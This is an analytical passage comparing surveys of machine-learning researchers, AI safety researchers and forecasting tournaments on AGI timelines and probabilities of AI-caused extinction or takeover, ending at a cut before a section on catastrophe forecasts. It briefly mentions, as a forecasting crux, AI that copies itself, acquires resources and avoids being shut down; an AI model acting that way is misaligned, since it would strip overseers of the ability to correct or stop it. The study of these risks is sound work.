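In late 2019, several months before OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a different team contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). About 20% responded, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Their combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2060.

The definition was easier to meet than AI Impacts' version because machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas AI Impacts required every task. Zhang and colleagues also combined the forecasts differently, by taking the median of the numbers that define each person's curve. This method gave a date of 2058 for the 2016 data, three years earlier than AI Impacts' figure. Timelines seem to have been stable between 2016 and 2019 on either method.

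The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019, and 5% in both 2022 and 2023, so it shows a rise after GPT-3 only if 2019 is the starting point. Zhang and colleagues also compared respondents' overall outlook in 2016 and 2019, on a scale where "on balance good" counts as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0. The average went from 0.52 to 0.59, which was not a statistically significant change. If risk estimates did rise after 2019, they had risen by summer 2022, when the forecast date for HLMI was still 2060.

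For this survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked everyone who had responded in 2016 to forecast HLMI again, using its original definition, and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

The published analysis can't show whether panel members who moved their dates also changed their risk estimates, because Zhang and colleagues pooled the panel's risk answers with everyone else's. A panel of 49 people would be too small to establish much anyway, and it ended before timelines began to shorten.

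### Does the flat result hold up?

The 2023 survey invited researchers from four more venues. If these researchers were unusually optimistic, their answers could have hidden a rise in the original group's risk estimates.

Grace and colleagues checked whether the broader 2023 sample explained the shift in forecast dates. That year, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from everyone else by about three months in their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and about six years in their forecasts for full automation. Both gaps are far too small to explain the overall shifts of 13 and 48 years. Grace and colleagues also say that the original group, 58% of the 2023 sample, had very similar opinions to the full sample, but their detailed comparison covers only dates. A similar breakdown of the risk answers would be the obvious next check, especially for the unexplained fall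 from 14% to 9%.

Who chose to respond could also have biased the results. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Neither difference appears to have affected the risk estimates much. The median answer to the extinction question was 5% in both industry and academia, and seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes.

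How much respondents had thought about the subject may matter more. The median probability of extinction was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought little. The appendix is unclear about the size of this effect for the long-run question. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, but another table gives a median of 5% for those who had "thought more". These figures can't both be right if they describe the same group. Still, a change in the share of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject could raise or lower the average between surveys without anyone changing their mind.

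The forecast dates also appear inconsistent. Respondents put HLMI in 2047 and full automation of labour in 2116, about 70 years later. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* objects that this makes no sense, because machines that beat people at every task would leave no human occupations to automate. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they note that people forecasting full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that only those forecasting HLMI were told to assume no major disruption to science.

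The trend in timelines also depends on which question is used. The full-automation date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Both measures show shorter timelines over that last interval, so it can still be used to compare timelines with risk estimates. But neither date is very reliable as a precise forecast.

Answers about specific tasks moved much less than either. Of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts included in both 2022 and 2023, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Perhaps ChatGPT changed researchers' general impression of how close human-level AI was more than their expectations for specific tasks. Researchers whose HLMI dates moved for that reason might well not have reconsidered their estimates of the risk.

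Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined how to turn the surveys' timeline answers into a forecast. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the work makes several improvements to the original method and comes with open-source code. Better statistics could change the 2023 survey's aggregate forecast date, and perhaps how far it moved from 2022, but they would not change the answers about catastrophe.

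### Do researchers with earlier dates give higher risks?

Comparing averages can hide a link between the two beliefs, because researchers with early dates might give much higher risks than their colleagues even if the overall median does not change. Grace and colleagues do not report a correlation between individuals' dates and risks, but they have put the anonymised data online, so other researchers could calculate one. The number of people who answered each question in 2023 implies that at least 1,640 gave both a usable HLMI forecast and an answer about its long-run effects.

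The closest published evidence compares researchers by where they took their undergraduate degree. Those who studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years sooner than others did. They also gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice the figure for those who studied in Europe or North America. This is consistent with earlier expected dates going with higher risk estimates.

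On the long-run question, however, the Asian group, like everyone else, gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and it gave a higher chance to an extremely good one (15%, compared with 10%). These groups differ in many ways besides their timelines, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether one belief affects the other.

There is also some reason to expect only a weak correlation between timelines and estimates of danger. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a person's date for human-level AI and their dates for nearer milestones, such as an AI writing a bestselling novel. If two forecasts about the speed of progress aren't clearly related, a forecast about speed and an estimate of danger may not be either.

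Even a strong correlation between short timelines and high risk estimates would not show that shortening someone's timeline raises their risk estimate, since both views may be common in the same social circles. To test for that effect, AI Impacts would have to survey the same people again.

### Objections to the risk questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist, an assumption that not every researcher accepts, and argued that almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarm.

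In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to criticism of the method by arguing that people had underestimated how robust it was. She noted that the survey asked about risk in four different ways and got similar answers. Her reply addresses the complaint about assuming HLMI fairly well, because only the long-run question makes that assumption and the medians on the other three were 5% or 10%.

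Comparing AI Impacts' four versions of the question does less to address the broader complaint that asking about extinction at all makes it seem more likely. All four mention human extinction, so they could all raise estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers may be harder to sway, but none of the four versions tests this.

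The objection matters less for the trend in stated probabilities than for their level. If the wording inflates every answer by a similar amount, a rise between 2022 and 2023 would still have shown up. The comparison would be distorted only if the effect changed, for example because publicity around the 2022 results led more sceptics like Dietterich to skip the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients were increasingly likely to know of the survey already. Their checks on who took part cover characteristics such as region and career stage, so they can't rule out that more sceptics stayed away.

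### After 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace wrote on 30 July 2025, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results should be out soon, but they do not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The available series therefore stops in October 2023, before the first reasoning models and the coding agents that led many forecasters to shorten their timelines again in 2026.

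In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half of the respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This is a policy preference, so it can't be compared with the earlier 5% medians. Someone could favour slowing down because they fear mass unemployment or cyberattacks, without having raised their estimate of the chance of extinction.

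The nearest earlier figure is from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose something faster. The 35% is not directly comparable with the figure of more than half in 2026, because the surveys asked different questions. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general and did not offer stopping as an option. AI was also developing much faster by 2026, so a researcher whose ideal speed had not changed since 2023 could have gone from wanting progress to continue at its current pace to wanting it to slow down.

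## Surveys of AI safety researchers in 2021 and 2026

AI safety researchers give much higher catastrophe probabilities than machine-learning researchers do, but it is hard to tell whether the safety researchers' estimates have risen. The median answers in two surveys published in 2021 were 10% and 30% for roughly the same outcome, and the median in a February 2026 survey was 25%. The three surveys used different questions, and nobody has followed the same researchers over time.

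### Two surveys nine months apart

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (published 2021) in August 2020, two months after OpenAI opened access to GPT-3. They wrote to 135 people at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied (56%).

Respondents chose from a list the figure closest to their estimate of "the probability that there will be an existential catastrophe due to AI". The median answer was 10% (mean 23%) for the main version of the question, which had no time limit, and 5% (mean 12%) for the next 50 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and that the median was about 25% assuming nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe.

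Rob Bensinger ran the other survey in May 2021. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. He sent the survey to about 117 people who worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or two university research centres, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied. Bensinger (2021) published the questions before the results, in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, so that readers could guess the answers.

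Both of his questions asked how likely the future was to turn out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. They differed in the cause:

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | 20% | 30% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | 30% | 40% |

Bensinger had expected even higher answers. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at the main organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one about safety research. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 did. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017, when he first made the prediction.

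### Why the answers differed so much

Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people intended (the "misalignment question") is the closer match to the 2020 survey. Its median answer was three times that survey's median. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between the means, which would be more than three and a half standard errors if the answers to both surveys were about as spread out as those in the 2026 survey.

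The gap is more puzzling because Bensinger's misalignment question covers far fewer causes than the survey by Clarke and his co-authors, so it should have received lower answers. That survey counted a catastrophe as due to AI if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes deliberate misuse, wars that AI makes worse, and even a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had one been built. When a reader raised that last case, Clarke and his co-authors confirmed that they had meant to include it and said their instructions should have been clearer.

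A rough adjustment shows how much this matters. The 2020 respondents also divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among several scenarios, and on average they gave about half of it to the three that involved misaligned AI. Half of their 23% mean is about 12%, compared with 40% in Bensinger's survey. (The product of two averages is only approximate here, because people who saw more risk overall may also have put more of it down to misalignment.)

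The wording of the outcome, by contrast, probably raised the estimates. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, which some people take to mean extinction. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to the misalignment question but said a narrower reading would lower this to about 15%. The broad reading included futures in which AI never became capable enough to help people achieve the best outcomes. Another respondent couldn't tell whether to count a future far better than the present that could have been better still.

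The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger let people write any number, while the 2020 survey had them choose from a list. The list started with the lowest option, 0.0001%, and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%, which can make low answers look normal.

One of the 43 people who gave an affiliation in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of the 27 who gave one in 2021. Bensinger reported that MIRI respondents' mean answer to the misalignment question was 80%, while respondents from other named organisations had a mean of 27.8% and a median of 26%.

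MIRI's larger share therefore explains some of the gap in the means but much less of that in the medians. Excluding the five known MIRI staff lowers Bensinger's mean from 40% to about 35%. Also excluding the 17 people who gave no affiliation, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, lowers it to 28%. But the median among everyone else is 26%, more than twice the 10% from 2020. OpenAI staff, whom Clarke and his co-authors had not surveyed, don't explain the remaining gap either, since their median was also 26% and their mean was only 21%.

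Some respondents may also have given higher answers because they knew that Bensinger worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. Nobody has tested how much each of these differences contributed. An experiment could do so fairly cheaply by randomly assigning each member of one group to one of the two sets of questions.

### The 2026 survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invite-only event that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs for people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people who were due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published.

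The median answer to "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Nobody gave less than 5%, which was the median answer of machine-learning researchers to most of AI Impacts' risk questions.

The question did not mention AI. Most people at an event like this presumably had AI in mind, but one respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately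 handed power to a successor species that kept many human values. The 25% could therefore be well above the respondents' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, depending on how many read the question broadly.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Among the 48 who answered an optional question, the median date for a 25% chance was 2030. Several said their dates would have been earlier if the definition had excluded physical jobs.

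### Earlier dates and higher risks

Respondents to the Summit survey gave both a year for AGI and a risk estimate, and those who gave earlier years tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between year and risk was −0.25.

This is a weak relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in one set of answers that a straight line drawn through the other can account for:

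(−0.25)² = 0.0625, or about 6%.

The other 94% comes from everything else people disagreed about. Someone who guessed the group's average for every respondent's risk estimate would typically be wrong by about 24 percentage points, the standard deviation of the answers. Knowing each respondent's predicted AGI date would reduce that error only to about 23 points.

The slope is less trivial than the 6% suggests. With this correlation, people who expect AGI one standard deviation earlier than average (roughly four years, judging by the published range of dates) would on average give a risk estimate about 6 points higher. But with 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no relationship.

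Given the question's wording, a weak link between AGI timelines and risk estimates was to be expected. Every respondent's 50% date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, so most probably thought AGI was very likely before 2100. An earlier date could therefore raise their estimate of risk this century mainly by making AGI more dangerous, as the earlier calculations showed.

Even a strong correlation between respondents' AGI dates and their risk estimates would be weak evidence of how anyone's views had changed. The correlation depends only on how respondents differ from one another, so it would not change if everyone had moved their AGI date ten years earlier since 2020 and kept the same risk estimate. It would also not change if everyone's risk estimate had doubled.

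Selection could also have weakened the correlation. People who expect AGI late have less reason to join the field unless they think it will be very dangerous, so the attendees who expect it late may be unusually worried. In a broader group, the link between earlier dates and higher risk estimates might be clearer.

### Did the answers rise?

| Survey date | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
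| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | Future drastically worse because of misaligned AI | None | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Estimates seem to have risen a lot since August 2020. The 2026 survey's time limit, 2100, falls between the two that Clarke and his co-authors used, so their respondents' median for a catastrophe before then would presumably have been between 5% and 10%. The Summit's median was at least two and a half times that.

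The answers were slightly lower in 2026 than in May 2021, even though the 2026 question covered more causes. The time limit might explain some of the fall, and so might the vaguer outcome in Bensinger's question.

The two early surveys differ from each other by 20 points at the median and 17 at the mean, more than the 2026 survey differs from either. Safety researchers' estimates are unlikely to have tripled in nine months, so the gap suggests roughly how much survey results can vary with the questions and respondents. That variation is large enough to hide a substantial rise in estimates or produce a false one.

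Shorter timelines also don't explain the whole apparent rise since 2020. In that survey, the median risk for the next 50 years was half the median with no time limit. If shorter timelines moved all of the later risk into this century, but didn't change how dangerous people thought AGI would be or how likely it was to arrive eventually, the 2100 median would rise to 10% at most. The Metaculus figures imply that AGI is more dangerous the sooner it arrives, which raised the all-time total by about a third in the earlier example. Even with the same increase here, the median would reach only about 13%, though the mean would reach about 31%, much closer to the Summit's 34%. So if the rise is real, the typical respondent must also have become more worried for some other reason, unless the Summit attracted more worried people.

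The surveys can't show whether respondents' timelines shortened, because Bensinger did not ask for AGI dates and the published results of the 2020 survey don't include any. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at one of the organisations in both surveys, had a median forecast of about 2050, but this was one person's forecast and used a different definition.

In their 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues found that 69% of respondents had, since entering the field, lowered their probability that a single hostile AI system would rapidly become capable of taking over the world. This may not mean that they had become less worried overall, because some could have moved the probability to other disasters that they now expected to happen first. The finding also relies on respondents remembering what they used to think.

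### Who gets asked

After the Summit results were published, people argued about whom they represented. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and presented the survey as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

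The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people with certain views. They were less convinced that the memos had swayed people, because attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them. The complaint about the memos also mainly concerned a question on how to divide resources between different risks, so it is a weaker objection to the probability estimates.

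Another commenter worried more about seniority than about who shared whose ideas. He listed five schools of thought, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning. He argued that only a few people in each were thought leaders, and that surveying a large gathering would average their opinions with those of many other people. An attendee thought that about half of the five schools had been decently represented. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes an earlier edition, which was for about 160 people, and explains that it was not an attempt to gather those doing the most valuable work.

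A third commenter pointed out that selection affects timelines as well as risk estimates, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. The Summit's 2033 median is therefore probably earlier than the median among AI experts generally.

The effect of self-selection can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper names self-selection as a likely reason for the difference, along with changes to the wording and answer format and two years of AI progress. The Harvard audience's mean was even higher than the Summit's, though the Summit was full of existential risk professionals.

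Surveys of worried people could still show a rise if they recruited respondents in the same way each time, but these surveys did not. The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to staff at named research organisations. The 2026 survey went to people invited to an event, and its published results include only the answers of those who consented. The field also gained and lost members over those years.

### Readings in between

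Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from late 2022, would be the most useful link between the 2021 and 2026 surveys. Just before ChatGPT came out, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of AI governance about both the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and the date of transformative AI, and 107 responded. But it shares the results only on request, and asks readers to follow a policy on passing them on.

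In April 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture asked its own staff about extinction and when AGI would arrive. Sala (2023) based the questions in *Conjecture internal survey* on earlier public surveys so that the answers could be compared. One question was very close to AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI. The survey received only 23 responses, all from one company, so a difference from the 2021 figures could easily reflect whom Conjecture had hired.

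CEA also surveyed AI safety experts in 2023, but asked about recruitment and strategy rather than probabilities. Justen, Base and Li contacted 54 people, received 19 replies, and warned readers to treat them as the views of experts "well-known to experienced CEA employees". About eight respondents wanted the field to pace itself because they expected the next five to ten years to offer good opportunities to influence AI. This suggests they did not expect AGI almost immediately, though it is very indirect evidence of their timelines.

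*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the largest survey of the period, in which the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Those researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years. Two years later, only 22% of the Summit's respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2030, so the two groups may not have differed much on this point. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher commenting under the Summit results, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, but the survey had no near-term question that could show how many others agreed.

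## Forecasting tournaments, platforms and expert panels

Organisers of forecasting projects have seldom asked the same group about AI catastrophe twice. The clearest exception is a small study that began soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. Worried experts in the study lowered their median probability from 25% to 20%, while sceptics stayed near 0.1%. Other groups shortened their timelines or came to expect more from AI, but each published only one comparable risk figure. Their forecasts still help to estimate how much a shorter timeline should have changed their risk estimates.

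### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides.

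The institute gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest guesses scored best.

Hadshar reports the median forecasts below. Catastrophe here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

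| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters also expected advanced AI later than the AI experts did. According to Hadshar, their median date for a system that passes four set tests was 2060, compared with 2046 for the nine AI experts who answered. Superforecasters put the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at 1% by 2030, about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts, only five of whom answered this question, put it at 9%, 46% and 87%.

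Differences in when AI experts and superforecasters expected AGI explain little of their disagreement about extinction by 2100. The experts' probability of AGI by then was about 1.2 times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction was eight times as high.

If the superforecasters had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2100, but had kept the same estimate of extinction risk given AGI, their extinction forecast would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.5%. Repeating the 2050 question would be a far better test of how shorter timelines affect risk forecasts.

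Several of the teams' arguments for low forecasts did not depend on when AGI would arrive. Some participants thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Someone who accepts this argument could move their AGI forecast decades earlier and still consider extinction very unlikely. Other participants doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time, since it might need new scientific breakthroughs. They would have more reason than the first group to raise their risk estimates after the progress of the next four years.

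Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views despite months of discussion. They suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

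### The survey after the tournament

The institute surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming famous. The survey is a poor measure of whether their timelines changed, because only one question about powerful AI kept its original wording. That question was about the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100.

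The superforecasters' median rose only slightly, from 2.75% to 3%. The AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%, but the first figure came from five people and the second from 23, so most of the change could be due to who answered.

The survey's other arrival questions, including the one on which superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, used new definitions. Some answers also conflicted with each other. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed it would arise within 50 years.

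The institute later asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, whereas the tournament had asked about AI-caused extinction without that assumption. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% when the same people answered the tournament's question. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2% in the tournament.

Taken at face value, these numbers show how strongly the superforecasters connected arrival with risk. If *r* is the risk of extinction by 2100 when AGI has not arrived by 2070, then

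0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × r

which makes *r* about 0.11%. A superforecaster with these views who raised the chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 50% should therefore raise the extinction forecast to about 0.55%, or two and a half times what it was. Even a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would give only 1%, half of what the AI experts had said in the tournament. (The calculation treats group medians as one person's beliefs, so it is only a rough guide.)

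Hadshar treats the new answers as forecasts of extinction from AI, but the question as quoted doesn't name a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from *any* cause by 2100 was also 1%. People who took the wording literally may have meant that AGI by 2070 would make no difference to the total. The apparent quadrupling is probably best treated as an upper limit on how much AGI's arrival affected the forecasts.

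At least one participant did become more worried. In a discussion of the results after the institute published them in July 2023, this person recalled putting the chance of AI extinction at 22% during the tournament and said the figure would now be significantly higher, probably in the 30s. That is an increase of about half, but it comes from one unusually worried forecaster who volunteered the information and had not built a new model.

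### The 2023 study of sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them. Over eight weeks the two groups read, debated and made forecasts together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

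At the start and at the end, participants gave the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Over the same months, the Metaculus date for AGI fell to 2031. So the news that convinced many forecasters that AGI was close also convinced some worried experts that people would handle it better. A five-point change in the median of a group of 11 is weak evidence, but the explanation is more useful because it shows how estimates of catastrophe risk can fall while AGI timelines shorten.

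The definition of existential catastrophe was narrow. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Permanent disempowerment would not count unless it involved extinction or such a collapse. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who otherwise shared the concerned group's views, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome and that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

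#### The sceptics expected powerful AI too

The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics' low estimates of risk therefore do not seem to come from doubt that AGI would arrive this century. The forecast covered only cognitive work, however, and some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

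The two groups disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

For the sceptics, then, when AI becomes good at cognitive work has little to do with when it becomes dangerous. They could move the first date from 2080 to 2030 and leave the second in the twenty-fifth century. If they brought the date of displacement into this century, their estimate of the risk by 2100 might rise a great deal. They gave a 30% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause one of a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, with most of the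 danger before 2100.

The same reader pointed out that the displacement question is also ambiguous. It is unclear whether the question covers people who rely on AI advisers that faithfully represent them, or people who slowly turn themselves into artificial intelligences. Differences in how respondents read the question could explain some of the 405-year difference, though surely not most of it.

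#### What would have changed their minds

Much of the project was a search for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change participants' estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

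Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not look like strong cruxes, even though benchmark results and economic impact are much of what leads people to shorten their timelines. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group cared more about whether alignment research was working. Someone in either group could therefore see AI improve faster than expected and have little reason to revise their estimate of the risk.

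### Checking the tournament's AI forecasts

AI improved faster than the tournament's participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on each of the four AI benchmarks.

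| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more, and had also given much lower risk figures. If people gave the lowest estimates because they had failed to see how fast AI was moving, they now had a reason to raise them. It is unknown whether they did, because the institute compared each person's accuracy with their 2022 risk forecasts and did not report any new ones.

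It found no meaningful correlation between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk, for AI or for other threats. This doesn't show whether people who underestimated AI were too relaxed about the danger, because the accuracy scores cover all kinds of questions. Participants were also far too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and on those questions the domain experts' median forecasts missed by more than the superforecasters'. Someone's accurate forecasts about climate technology could therefore offset bad ones about AI. Comparing risk forecasts with accuracy on the four AI questions alone would be more informative, although four questions are very few.

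### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A panel that the institute started in 2025 is more likely to detect changes of mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts about AI every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to continue these rounds, which it calls waves, until 2028.

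| Wave | Date | What participants forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June to August 2025 | How fast AI would progress by 2030, and its impact by 2040 |
| 8 | April to May 2026 | The date of AGI, and the impact by 2040 again |
| 9 | May to June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

In the repeated question, participants gave the probability that AI would reach each level of a ten-level scale of technologies by 2040. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

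Nearly three quarters of the 264 experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The scale also combines how soon AI arrives with how quickly people adopt it, so the changes are weak evidence of shorter timelines. They are not evidence about risk, because a high level could be wonderful or terrible.

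The AGI dates from Wave 8 have no earlier counterpart. The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). They put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median is around 2057. Superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, they had expected it 14 years later than the AI experts did, although the people and definitions were different.

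#### A corrected figure

The institute at first misreported one of the panel's early results. It wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Readers pointed out that participants had actually forecast what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that this scenario best matched reality.

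The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, in which AI remains a useful assistant. These predicted vote shares are not probabilities, because an expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario should answer 30% whether they are 99% or only 51% sure of that share. The institute later changed its wording.

#### Catastrophe forecasts under slow and rapid progress

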